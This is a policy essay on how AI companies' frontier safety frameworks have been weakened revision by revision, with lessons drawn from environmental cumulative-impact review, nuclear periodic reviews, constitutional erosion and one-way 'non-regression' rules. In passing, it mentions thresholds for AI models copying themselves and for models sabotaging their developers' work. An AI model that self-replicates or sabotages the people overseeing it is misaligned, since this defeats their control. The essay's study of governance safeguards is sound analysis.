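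The same revision made two changes missing from its twelve-item changelog. OpenAI replaced its promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. Under a new footnote, models adapted from one below the "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no additional safeguards. The footnote resembles the year 6 amendment to the invented treaty, which stopped counting adaptation towards the cap. This exemption is reasonable for most adapted models, but risky if adaptations can add up to a new capability.

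Google DeepMind loosened a definition between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold in version 2.0, from February 2025, covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development to the point where progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0, seven months later, the model must actually have been used for this, and progress must be substantially accelerating "from historical rates". In announcing version 3.0, the company said it had sharpened its definitions.

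Removing the dates matters more than removing the "2x", which was only an example. Suppose progress ran at 10 points a year in 2020–2024, 14 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. The 2026 rate is double the 2020–2024 rate but only 43% above the 2025 rate, and the phrase "historical rates" leaves the company free to use either comparison. An acceleration spread over several years could therefore pass without ever looking substantial.

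xAI's framework lost a number too. Until June 2026 it accepted a model for release if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The newer text asks whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of security. The old bar was hardly demanding, but anybody with the test results could check whether a model had cleared it.

The changes went in both directions. Zhu counted ten strengthened commitments and six weakened ones in Google DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026. Meta's 2026 revision strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added 57 new ones.

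### Learning or erosion?

Developers wrote the first frameworks for systems that did not yet exist, so their guesses were probably wrong. The more favourable reading is that the revisions correct those guesses. The other is that competition leads developers to weaken the rules and justify each revision afterwards. If the original rules were cautious, most amendments would be loosenings under either reading, so Zhu's 75% figure is not evidence for one over the other.

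Developers can justify a revision by a change in the estimated danger or by the burden of the rules. In 2023, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later it concluded that the level of ability it had specified did not warrant them, which is a claim about the danger that evidence could disprove. Its reasons for version 3.0 of its framework were mostly about rivals, governments and feasibility, and none suggested that the models had turned out less dangerous than expected. They reflected what the company had learned about how others would behave.

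The timing of a revision is weaker evidence of erosion than it looks, because people also discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to follow it. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its stricter security standard in the same month that it first applied that standard, and rewrote its AI research threshold just as its models approached it. But some rules were tightened at such moments too, which weakens the suspicion. When Anthropic found it hard to rule out that its models had crossed the old research threshold, it committed to publishing reports on the risk that the models might sabotage its work.

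A fairer test would give independent experts the first and latest versions of a framework, without saying which is which, along with current evidence about the models, and ask which they would adopt. If the amendments reflect learning, most experts should prefer the latest. Developers could also help settle the question by stating, each time they loosen a rule, what finding would lead them to restore it.

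On the evidence so far, Anthropic seems to have made several of its early changes to testing methods because of what it had learned. The end of the unilateral pause looks more like a response to competition, as the company openly admitted. The redefinitions of the research threshold are harder to classify, because each had a reasonable argument for it but all of them moved the threshold in the same direction.

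### What the law compares

California and the EU now have rules for developers that revise their frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signing commits them to reassess their frameworks at least once a year. Each update must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and must reach the EU's AI Office within five business days.

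As Zhu describes them, both duties concern one revision at a time, so a developer can comply by explaining how the new version differs from the last, without comparing it with the first. Neither duty requires a list of every change, so a general remark about "refined" procedures may be enough. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. That would remove most of the vagueness, but each version would still be compared only with the previous one. The existing duties have had no visible effect on disclosure so far. Unidentified changes made up 60% of all changes in revisions before 2026 and 67% in those since, though eight revisions are too few to show much about the law's effect.

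Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which dates from December 2025, after the first three amendments to its main, voluntary policy. The company later withdrew the framework's first three versions from the site that hosts it, so readers can see the list of changes but cannot check them. In July 2026 it revised the framework's threshold for automated AI research to match version 3.4 of the main policy. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that amends a commitment before departing from its original terms would presumably not be fined.

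A legal minimum can even give a company a reason to loosen its rules. Microsoft attributed its new twelve-month interval to regulatory obligations, and twelve months is the longest interval the EU Code allows. The AI Office receives every update, so it could track the changes by comparing the newest text with the oldest one it holds, but nothing in the duties Zhu describes requires anyone to do so.

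## Cumulative-effect review: how it works and how well it has worked

*Cumulative-effect review* judges a change together with earlier ones and foreseeable later ones. American environmental agencies had to do this for most of the past fifty years, though nobody requires it of the EU's AI Office. Regulations from 1978 told federal agencies to consider projects together, because a mine, a road and a housing estate may each do little harm to a valley but together ruin it. The agencies' record is probably the best evidence on whether this kind of review can stop a series of small loosenings.

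### The choices inside a review

To review an amendment's cumulative effect, someone has to decide which earlier changes count, which later ones to expect, what baseline to measure from, how large a total is too large, and who may refuse a proposal that exceeds that limit. In year 6 of the invented treaty, the delegates agreed to stop counting the adaptation of finished systems towards the cap. They could have reviewed that amendment in very different ways, depending on these decisions.

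| Choice | Narrow answer | Broad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier changes | Only changes to the definition of a run, and there are none | Every amendment since year 0 |
| Later changes | Only amendments that someone has already proposed | Likely requests too, such as companies asking for the laboratories' exemption |
| Starting point | The current rules, so the largest legal run doubles | The original treaty, so it grows twentyfold |
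| Limit | None; delegates weigh each case | A fixed ceiling, such as 500 units |
| Power to refuse | Delegates note the review and vote | An amendment that breaks the ceiling fails |

A committee that chose every narrow answer could truthfully report that it had carried out a cumulative review, and the amendment would still pass. The choices also interact. If the treaty has a fixed ceiling of 500 units, the starting point hardly matters, because 2,000 exceeds the ceiling whatever the rules allowed the year before. Without a ceiling, even a delegate who knows about the twentyfold increase has to persuade the others that it is too large.

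### The American duty and its removal

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. If the effects are significant, the agency must write a full environmental impact statement; otherwise a shorter assessment may be enough. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that when several coal projects with combined effects on a region are awaiting approval, the agency must consider them together. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, adopted a broader requirement in its 1978 regulations. Its definition, quoted in Kerrane's *Cumulative Effects Analysis under NEPA Proposed 2020 Regulations*, covered a project's effect when added to those of all past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. It included harm from "individually minor but collectively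 significant actions taking place over a period of time".

Courts enforced this duty against agencies that divided up their work. *Turning a Blind Eye to the Environment* (Woolverton, 2021) describes a 1985 case in which the Forest Service had studied a forest road separately from the timber sales it would serve. Each seemed fairly harmless alone, but together they would destroy wolf habitat and wash sediment into the Salmon River, and the court required a single study. In a 2019 case about oil and gas wells, the government argued that it did not have to assess all the wells it predicted because no company had proposed to drill them all. According to Kerrane, the court disagreed because the government itself had called the wells reasonably foreseeable.

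In 2020 CEQ deleted the category of cumulative effects, following a presidential order to reduce burdens and delays. CEQ's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions* (2022) restored it. The deletion did not always change much in practice. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines, worked under the 2020 rules for about 15 months. One of its commissioners recalls in a statement on the FERC website that staff dropped the heading "Cumulative Effects" but still described the same neighbouring projects under "Environmental Trends and Planned Activities".

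The changes since 2025 go further. CEQ withdrew all its NEPA regulations in February 2025 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. Between those dates, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, explain that courts must now give agencies "substantial deference" and that an agency need not analyse projects that are separate in time or place or outside its control. The railway's reviewers could therefore leave out the oil wells at one end and the refineries at the other. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, argues that the decision replaces a test of what an agency can foresee with a test of what it has authority over. The new test is poorly suited to cumulative harm, because each agency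 may control only part of the harm.

Lower courts have followed. One appeals court wrote that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", as quoted by the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL). Another let the Forest Service study a mine without also studying a separate housing development, according to *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026). In June 2026 FERC approved a pipeline project in Ohio and Pennsylvania and endorsed the substance of its staff's cumulative analysis, but decided that a separate category for such effects "exceeds what NEPA requires", as quoted in Harvard EELP's *FERC Determined NEPA Does Not Require a Cumulative Impacts Analysis* (2026). In a separate statement, one commissioner agreed with the approval but warned that a small increase in air pollution can matter a great deal in a town that already has dirty air.

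On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), opponents now have 150 days instead of six years to challenge an environmental review, only people who commented on a project may sue, and a court that finds a flawed review can only send it back for correction. Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a critical memo on the October version of the bill, notes that the project's approval would stay in force while the agency corrects the review. He expects agencies to put minimal effort into their reviews, because a bad one no longer puts the project at risk. An earlier bill, which passed the House, would have gone further by forbidding agencies to consider the effects of separate projects.

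The duty to review small steps together was also loosened in steps. Once the regulations were gone, a court could still find that the statute required a cumulative analysis. After *Seven County*, it would usually accept the agency's choice of what to leave out. Under the new act, a court that finds the analysis inadequate cannot stop the project on that ground.

### What the reviews achieved

Even when the American duty was at its strongest, agencies often wrote thin reviews. In a 1995 study, McCold and Holman read 89 of the shorter assessments, all from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative impacts, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. Michael Smith examined 25 cumulative-impact disputes decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, between 1995 and 2004. The agencies lost about 60% of them.

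Agencies now do much better in court. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises developers, reviewed 44 decisions in *One Year After Seven County* (2026) and found that agencies had won over 80%. The National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) counted 13 published rulings and a success rate of about 92%. These figures cover every kind of NEPA dispute, so they are not directly comparable with Smith's. WilmerHale still considers cumulative effects a weak point for agencies that ignore an obviously adjacent project or skip the analysis, but it expects the risk to shrink as courts begin to apply the newer procedures. A court ruling is poor evidence of whether the valley could bear the combined effects, because it judges whether the agency did its paperwork properly.

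Canada's environmental assessment law also required cumulative assessment, with similar results. In 2006 Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig concluded that these assessments had fallen so far short of their promise that continuing in the same way did more harm than good. They blamed the practice of assessing cumulative effects project by project, since project sponsors wanted approval and had no reason to ask whether the region could sustain more development. Analysts knew little about ecological limits, accounted poorly for future development, and tended to treat cumulative effects as a separate chapter rather than as the real effect of the project. Duinker and Greig wanted governments to assess whole regions instead.

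One recurring fault in both countries is taking present conditions as the baseline. In 2005, CEQ told agencies that they could usually describe the combined effect of past actions without going through them one by one. This saves effort, but readers cannot tell from a description of a damaged valley that it used to be healthy. In *Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law*, a chapter of *Regulating a Thousand Cuts*, Nelson (2025) reviews evidence that even experienced observers lose track of slow decline. Researchers have found this "shifting baseline syndrome" among fishers in Indonesia, Mexico and Tanzania, for example.

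Measuring against the original baseline helps only if the reviewer reports the total loss. Suppose a wetland once covered 1,000 hectares, 300 remain, and a developer wants to drain 6. The project would drain 2% of the present wetland but only 0.6% of the original, so the older baseline makes the project look smaller. The total loss would rise from 70% to 70.6%.

Even then, the reviewer needs a limit to compare with 70.6%, and usually there is none. Nelson stresses that science can guide the choice of a limit but cannot settle it. People who value a desert oasis as cultural heritage may accept different changes from those who value it as habitat for an endangered fish.

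The problem gets worse when each applicant assesses only its own share. For example, a lake might be able to absorb 100 tonnes of phosphorus a year and already receive 90. Eight farms each apply to add 2 tonnes. Each can truthfully report that it would use 2% of the lake's capacity, but if the authority approves them all, the lake will receive 106 tonnes. No farm could have calculated that total, because it didn't know about the others' plans, and it had no power over them.

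Finally, many findings have no consequences. *NEPA Without CEQ* (2026) observes that nobody has ever used NEPA to overturn the substance of an agency's decision, since the law governs only the procedure. The substitute text in the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) says explicitly that nothing in the law "mandates a particular outcome". An agency could report that a project would destroy what remains of the valley and still approve it.

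The record may still understate what these reviews achieved. An agency that would have to publish an embarrassing total may redesign the project or never propose it, and nobody keeps a list of such projects. The case for review as a source of information rests largely on these unrecorded successes, so it is hard to test.

### What a working regime needs

Nelson identifies four functions that laws must perform together to control cumulative harm. They must define what they protect and what condition is acceptable, provide for collecting comparable information about that condition and everything that affects it, set rules that keep total harm within the acceptable range, and make the bodies involved coordinate.

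Nelson shows why information, which seems the easiest of these to get, is often lacking. Agencies of the same government record data in incompatible ways, and sometimes no institution has the job of combining them. Companies claim commercial secrecy, and officials may prefer not to know. Cutting the monitoring budget can interrupt a long series of measurements that is the only evidence of a trend. Even a complete total means little without the limit, because taking a given volume of water might be harmless in a large river and catastrophic in a small desert stream.

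American air pollution law limits cumulative increases in pollution where the air is cleaner than national standards require. Under a programme Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1977, regulators fix a baseline when the first large applicant in an area files for a permit. Pollution from all sources combined may then rise above that baseline only by a set amount. For sulphur dioxide, the yearly average may rise by 2 micrograms per cubic metre of air in large national parks and by 20 in most other places. Once earlier projects have used up the allowance, a new plant needs cuts elsewhere before it can open. Regulators therefore don't have to decide whether each new increase is serious.

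The frontier safety frameworks perform few of these functions. Their developers are like the farms around the lake, but some would also adjust the limit if another developer exceeded it.

### Splitting projects in Europe

EU law requires an environmental assessment for projects likely to have significant effects, and member states may use size thresholds to decide which smaller projects need one. Thresholds give developers a reason to divide a large project into small ones. They can also exempt thousands of unrelated small projects without anyone planning it.

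The European Court of Justice dealt with the second problem in 1999, in *Commission v Ireland*. Ireland required an assessment for peat extraction only above 50 hectares. Small-scale digging had become mechanised and far more intensive, and bogs of conservation value were disappearing, yet not one peat project had been assessed. The Court ruled that a country may not set thresholds by size alone if this exempts practically all projects of one kind, unless those projects together are unlikely to have significant effects. The ruling makes the threshold itself subject to review, rather than only individual projects. For a safety rule, the equivalent would be to estimate the combined harm from everything a screening threshold will let through before adopting the threshold.

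Later cases concerned the deliberate or convenient division of projects. In 2008 the Court considered Madrid's rebuilding of its ring road, which the city had treated as a series of separate projects, and held that a project could not be split to avoid assessment. In 2009 it considered a power line between Italy and Austria, and rejected the argument that the line needed no assessment because only about 7 kilometres lay in Austria, below the 15-kilometre threshold. It counted the whole line instead. In a 2011 case about Brussels airport, it held that if earlier building works had wrongly escaped assessment, the national court had to make sure that one took place by the time the authorities granted the later operating permit.

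These rulings require an assessment, but authorities can still approve the project. National courts can suspend or annul a permit granted without an assessment, so a developer who splits a project risks losing time and money. Under the new American act, a developer risks much less if the agency's review is poor.

### Reviewing the whole plant every ten years

Environmental reviews usually begin when someone proposes an action. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends that nuclear plants also undergo a *periodic safety review*, normally every ten years, even if the owner plans no changes. EU law has required a review at least every ten years since 2014. These reviews are meant, among other things, to catch the cumulative effects of ageing and of modifications made since the last review.

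The IAEA's 2013 guide divides the review into 14 topics, including the plant's design, the actual condition of its equipment, its accident analyses, its procedures and its management. For each topic, the company compares the plant with current standards and lists strengths and shortcomings. It then judges all the findings together, because several minor shortcomings in different areas may combine into a serious one. The company proposes improvements, and the regulator decides whether the plant may continue operating and on what conditions.

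Cumulative-effect reviews can lead to required safety improvements. In 2021 the French regulator set out the improvements that 32 of the country's oldest reactors would need to run beyond their fortieth year, aiming to bring them closer to the safety of the newest design. The American regulator has not adopted such reviews and relies on continuous oversight, including its incomplete tracking of added risk.

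The periodic review's baseline also moves, but with the standards instead of with the plant. That works well as long as the standards get stricter. If they have loosened over the same ten years, a plant could pass its review and be less safe than before. A company that uses its full 10% allowance every year could also more than double the frequency of an accident in that time. Still, unlike the review of a single change, the periodic review covers changes too small to need approval and can reopen decisions that everyone had considered settled.

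### The Frankenstate

Constitutions have no numerical risk measure like a nuclear reactor's core damage frequency, so a review of a constitution as a whole has to rely on judgement. Hungary is the best-known test. The Fidesz party won two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, amended the constitution repeatedly in its first year, and then replaced it. When critics objected to a provision, the government could often point to another European democracy that had the same one.

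Kim Lane Scheppele, an American scholar of constitutional law, answered this defence in *The Rule of Law and the Frankenstate* (2013). She used "Frankenstate", after Frankenstein's creature, for a state that combines reasonable parts of democratic systems into something monstrous. She thought governance checklists do not work because inspectors will approve each part, when the problem lies in how the parts work together.

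Hungary's electoral system shows the difference. Britain elects its members of parliament from single districts where the candidate with the most votes wins, many countries add party lists, and American politicians routinely redraw district boundaries. Hungary combined all three with unusual rules for transferring surplus votes. In 2014 Fidesz and its ally won about 45% of the list vote and 133 of the 199 seats, just enough for the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution again.

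European institutions mostly reviewed Hungary's legal changes one at a time. When Hungary abruptly lowered the retirement age of judges from 70 to 62, the Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that this was unlawful age discrimination. By then the government had filled many of the posts. The ruling was correct about age discrimination, but the larger concern was that the government was replacing senior judges. Scheppele proposed that the European Commission bundle several violations into one case, so that the Court could judge the pattern.

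If she is right that a set of ordinary rules can be unacceptable as a whole, a hostile reviewer can make that accusation against almost any set, and a government cannot know in advance whether its next reform will make the whole unacceptable. Reviewers can reduce this danger by testing for a result that people can check. For a constitution, they might ask how large a majority of voters the opposition would need to win power. For the invented treaty, they could ask what is the most dangerous thing a company can now do while obeying every rule. In year 9 the answer is a run of 2,000 units, and the delegates could have worked that out without agreeing on which amendment was to blame.

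### Delay, and the last applicant

Cumulative review takes time and money, and its critics have a real case. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, defended the commission's change by promising not to "waste valuable staff and applicant time and money" on work the law did not require (Anchondo and Farah, 2026, *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*). The study of the Utah railway ran to more than 3,600 pages, and an appeals court still found it incomplete. The House Natural Resources Committee (2024) put the average length of a lawsuit over an impact statement at 4.2 years. That figure covers only projects that went to court, but the threat of a lawsuit also leads agencies to write longer studies for other projects.

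Delay can harm the environment that reviews are meant to protect, because wind farms and power lines need permits too. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) reports that the new act divided unions and the clean-energy industry from environmental and tribal groups. *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a letter from environmental law scholars (Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues, 2026), supported building clean energy quickly but objected that the act leaves people with no remedy even after they have proved a violation. Bookbinder, who opposed the bill, concedes that agencies told to redo a review usually reach the same decision, so cancelling a permit often just postpones the project and makes it more expensive.

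The other complaint is that this kind of review is unfair to newcomers. Suppose a region allows 100 units of pollution, and ten old factories emit 10 each. An eleventh would emit only 4 and employ more people than any of the others. If reviewers can only accept or refuse the newest proposal, they must refuse this factory because the older ones have already used up the limit.

A ceiling of 500 units would also have blocked the hospitals' request in year 6 of the invented treaty, although most of the danger came from the laboratories' exemption and the higher cap. Under the original treaty, the same change to the definition would have allowed a run of only 200 units. A reviewer could instead grant the request and narrow the exemption, but only with the power to reopen earlier amendments. The new American law seems to make such reopening harder. In Bookbinder's reading, the bill locks in the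 terms of existing permits even if circumstances change, so any later restriction would fall on newcomers.

Trading can ease the problem when all the harm is of one kind. In 1990 Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power plants at 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level, and let plants buy and sell shares of the cap. A new plant could open by buying a share from an older one that could cut its emissions more cheaply. Total emissions fell below the cap in 2007. Trading would work less well for safety rules, because better security at one laboratory does not make up for a reckless experiment at another.

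### Where review stopped a sequence

Some cumulative reviews have stopped a series of approvals. The clearest example comes from north-eastern British Columbia, Canada, where the province had approved wells, roads, pipelines and logging for decades in the territory of the Blueberry River First Nations. Most of that territory lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance. The Nations had joined a treaty in 1900 that promised they could continue to hunt, trap and fish. No single permit broke that promise, but in *Yahey v British Columbia* (2021) the province's Supreme Court held that the permits together had done so. It barred the province from approving further activity that added to the breach, but suspended the order for six months so that the two sides could negotiate. Their January 2023 agreement limits new disturbance from oil and gas development to 750 hectares a year.

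The Netherlands had a similar shock over nitrogen pollution, mainly from farms, which was damaging its nature reserves. EU law lets a country approve a project near a protected site only if it is certain that the project will not harm the site, alone or in combination with others. From 2015 the Dutch government exempted projects that added less than 0.05 moles of nitrogen per hectare per year, and let somewhat larger ones go ahead after a simple notification. It counted on future cuts in nitrogen pollution to offset these additions. In 2019 the country's highest administrative court struck the scheme down because those cuts were not certain. The ruling put about 18,000 building projects in doubt. To allow some new houses to be built, the government cut the daytime speed limit on motorways to 100 kilometres an hour.

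In both cases the limit predated the applications and applied to the cumulative total. People outside the government could go to court, and the court could forbid the next approval. Most American impact statements and the Canadian assessments that Duinker and Greig criticised lacked such a limit, the power to refuse, or both, so they could only record the decline. Hungary is an intermediate case. In 2018 the European Parliament voted for a procedure that could have suspended the country's voting rights, but sanctions required the agreement of every other member government and were never imposed. In 2022 the governments froze about €6.3 billion of its EU funds over corruption risks, which required only a qualified majority.

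Cumulative-effect review succeeded late in both countries. By 2019 most of the Netherlands' nitrogen-sensitive habitat received more nitrogen than it could tolerate, so the review stopped thousands of builders and farmers at once because of decades of earlier approvals. A review that began sooner would have stopped fewer people and burdened each of them less.

In 2021 the Dutch parliament tried to get around the limit by exempting emissions from the construction phase of projects, which are temporary and mostly small, but in 2022 the same court struck down that exemption too. Parliament could not change the limit itself, because it came from an EU directive that the Netherlands cannot amend alone. The American duty had less protection. CEQ created it by regulation and could withdraw it the same way. Congress then needed only an ordinary act to decide what courts could do about a bad review,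 and that act passed the Senate by 62 to 33.

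## Rules that make loosening harder than tightening

The Dutch nitrogen limit outlasted the American review duty largely because it was harder to amend. Lawmakers have tried to make rules harder to loosen than to tighten by forbidding loosening, barring some amendments no matter how large the majority, setting different procedures for loosening and tightening, and letting relaxations expire.

Requiring a second independent review for loosening a rule, but not for tightening it, would stop many harmful changes while mostly just delaying good ones. In an earlier example, reviewers wrongly passed a slightly harmful loosening 30% of the time, so a company that resubmitted it every year had an 83% chance of success within five years. With two independent reviews, its chance falls to 9% per attempt and 38% over five years. If reviewers recognise a good loosening 70% of the time, it passes both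 reviews 49% of the time and has a 97% chance of passing within five years. Its average wait rises from 1.4 years to about two. Real reviewers share information and prejudices, so the gain would be smaller than this.

### Standards that may only get stricter

A *non-regression rule* forbids any reduction, however small, in an existing standard of protection, so small reductions cannot add up. A moving baseline also does no harm, because it can only move towards more protection.

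American law has barred the weakening of efficiency standards for household appliances since 1987, when Congress adopted a compromise between an environmental group and the appliance industry. The Energy Department must reconsider its standards periodically, but it "may not prescribe any amended standard" that lets a product use more energy. The Second Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004) tested this ban. In January 2001, during a change of administration, the department published a rule raising the minimum efficiency score for central air conditioners, which measures cooling per unit of electricity, from the 10 set by Congress to 13. Manufacturers had until 2006 to comply. The new administration postponed the rule's formal effective date, then suspended it indefinitely, and finally replaced 13 with 12. It argued that the ban did not apply before a standard's effective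 date, so the postponed standard had never been protected.

A standard of 12 was tighter than the 10 then in force but looser than the published 13. The court used 13 as the baseline, because the law treats a standard as settled once it is published. The department had also issued its own definitions of when the ban on loosening began. Accepting them would have let the department decide when the ban restrained it.

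The Clean Water Act's version, also from 1987, applies to permits that limit what a factory or sewage works may discharge. Elder's *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules* describes a typical case, in which an official sets a limit by professional judgement because no national guideline exists, and a later guideline is looser. The permit holder generally cannot switch to the looser limit. Legal Planet's *Legal Safeguards Against Deregulation* (2025) points out that this gives companies less reason to lobby for weaker national rules, since their own permits stay strict.

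This rule allows a limit to be loosened if the plant has changed substantially, if the official made a technical mistake, if events beyond the holder's control leave no other remedy, or if the holder installed the required equipment, ran it properly and still missed the limit. New information can also justify a looser limit, but revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count as new information. That exclusion blocks a kind of loosening that is easy to miss, in which the limit stays the same but the method of measuring changes. Even when an exception applies, the new limit may not be weaker than the current national guideline or cause a breach of the water quality standard.

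The European Union has a rule of this kind that protects the independence of judges. In 2019 a Maltese campaign group, Repubblika, challenged the prime minister's power over judicial appointments. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a member state may not amend its laws in a way that brings about "a reduction in the protection of the value of the rule of law". Malta still won, because a 2016 reform had added a committee to vet candidates. Three months later the Court applied the same principle against Poland's new disciplinary regime for judges.

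A non-regression rule compares a country's law with that country's own past, which partly answers the Hungarian government's defence that some other democracy had the same provision. However, the rule protects less in a country that joined with weak courts, and it is debatable whether the Court should compare a reform with the law at accession or with the best law the country has had since.

### Ways round a one-way rule

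The appliance law limits showerheads to 2.5 gallons of water a minute, and the ban on weakening covers that limit. The limit has stayed the same, but the definition of "showerhead" proved easier to change. For years the Department of Energy counted all the heads in one product together. Its December 2020 rule (Department of Energy, 2020) applied the limit to each head separately, so a product with three heads could use 7.5 gallons a minute. The next administration reversed this. According to NRDC's *DOE Finalizes Reversal of Trump-era Showerhead Rule*, the flow of such products was two to four times the limit. In April 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) repealed the definition on the president's order and called its decision "nondiscretionary".

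Exemptions work similarly. ASAP's *DOE finalizes showerhead rule allowing unlimited water waste*, a press release from an advocacy group, says that another 2020 rule freed some washers and dryers from any limit. The department adopted these exemptions despite the one-way rule, but when it later repealed them, a federal appeals court found the repeal arbitrary. According to the Utah Attorney General, whose state joined the lawsuit, the court faulted the department partly for not considering remedies short of full repeal.

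In May 2025 the department announced 47 proposals to cut regulations, most of them aimed at appliance standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) sets out the department's legal arguments. One is that the ban protects only the levels Congress wrote into the law, so the department can undo anything it added later. On that reading, it could have cut the air conditioner standard from 13 back to 10. The Research Service thinks the 2004 ruling conflicts with parts of this, but notes that courts have said little about the ban.

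A government that cannot weaken a standard can still stop defending it in court. *Supreme Court revives gas industry fight over Biden efficiency regs* (Farah, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider its ruling in favour of furnace and water heater standards, because the new administration no longer supported them.

Congress can also change the ban. Portuondo (2026), in *House approves bill gutting DOE authority over appliance efficiency*, reports that the House passed a bill in February 2026 by 217 votes to 190. The bill's text in the Congressional Record (2026) keeps the sentence that forbids weaker standards. But the Department of Energy would have to review each new standard within two years, and any it judged economically unjustified would have "no force or effect", except to stop states from setting their own standards. Dalban (2026), in *A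 New Bill Could Help Obstruct Future Energy Efficiency Standards*, describes a related Senate bill that one advocate said would make new standards "essentially impossible".

### Amendments that no majority may pass

India's constitution lets parliament amend it by a two-thirds vote, with the consent of half the states for some provisions, and its text originally placed no limit on what an amendment could do. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), the Supreme Court held by seven judges to six that parliament may amend any provision but may not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". Parliament responded in 1976 with an amendment declaring that its power to amend had no limits. In 1980 the Court struck down that declaration, reasoning that the limit on parliament's power to amend was itself part of the basic structure.

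Nearly all of these cases judged particular amendments. The Court has come closest to judging the cumulative effect of amendments in *I.R. Coelho* (2007), which concerned the Ninth Schedule, a list of laws that nobody could challenge for violating fundamental rights. Parliament created the list in 1951 to protect land reform and put 13 laws on it. By 2007 it held 284. The Court treated this growth as evidence that the list was no longer a narrow exception and allowed challenges to any law added since the 1973 judgment, but it left later courts to examine the laws one by one.

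Colombia's Constitutional Court came closer to judging the combined effect of successive changes. The constitution had limited presidents to a single four-year term. In 2004 Congress allowed one re-election, and in 2005 the Court accepted this, stressing that it was only one. Supporters of President Álvaro Uribe then organised a referendum on a third term. In 2010 the Court blocked it, partly because of irregularities in the campaign and in Congress, but also because the change would replace the constitution instead of amending it. The terms of central bankers, senior judges and other officials had been designed around a four-year presidency, and a president in office for twelve years could influence the choice of most of the people meant to check him. This reasoning depends on the total time in office, since the four extra years accepted in 2005 did not have that effect.

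Such doctrines are weak because they depend on judges and on wording that was not set down in advance. Bolivia's constitutional tribunal used the right to stand for election to abolish term limits in 2017, the year after voters had refused to extend them. *Rights into Structures* describes judges who reached the opposite result, deriving a two-term limit from the rights of voters. Gradual erosion is especially hard for a court to catch. Huq and Ginsberg (2018) expected slow decline to be a greater danger to American democracy than sudden collapse. They describe it as happening in elections, free speech and the courts at the same time, and judge the constitutional safeguards against it weak.

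### The ozone treaty's two procedures

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has separate procedures for adding a substance and for changing a limit. To control a new chemical, the parties must adopt an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. They added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, by amendment in 2016, and the United States ratified it in 2022. To change the timetable for a chemical already on the list, the parties can adopt an adjustment. If they cannot agree unanimously, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. About six months later, the adjustment binds every party, without ratification or a right to opt out.

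This made the treaty quick to tighten. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. An adjustment in 1990 changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996.

The treaty does not make loosening harder, though. The same vote could slow a timetable, and in 2018 the parties used an adjustment to permit a few small extra uses of some chemicals, such as servicing existing fire-fighting equipment. Adjustments have mostly tightened the rules because substitutes became available and the companies that made them gained from an earlier ban. If companies had stood to gain more from looser rules, the parties could probably have used the fast procedure to loosen them just as easily. To make loosening harder, a safety treaty that copied this arrangement would need to reserve the fast procedure for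 tightening.

If a rule is hard to loosen, a country that wants it loosened may leave the treaty instead, as Japan did with the whaling treaty. Members of that treaty need a three-quarters majority to change catch limits. They reached that majority in 1982, when they set the limits for commercial whaling at zero, and supporters of whaling have never had the votes to raise them. In 2019 Japan left and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. With a rule against engineered pandemics, one country leaving could be enough to defeat the rule's purpose.

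### Relaxations that lapse

With an expiry clause, an exemption ends unless someone collects the votes to keep it, instead of staying until someone collects the votes to remove it. The clause's effect depends on how often people renew exemptions. Suppose the earlier society still adopts ten loosenings a year, each adding 0.0001 to the yearly risk of catastrophe, but each one lapses after five years unless renewed.

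| Chance that each renewal succeeds | Amendments in force after 50 years | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 326 | 3.3% |
| 99% | 478 | 4.8% |
| No expiry clause | 500 | 5.0% |

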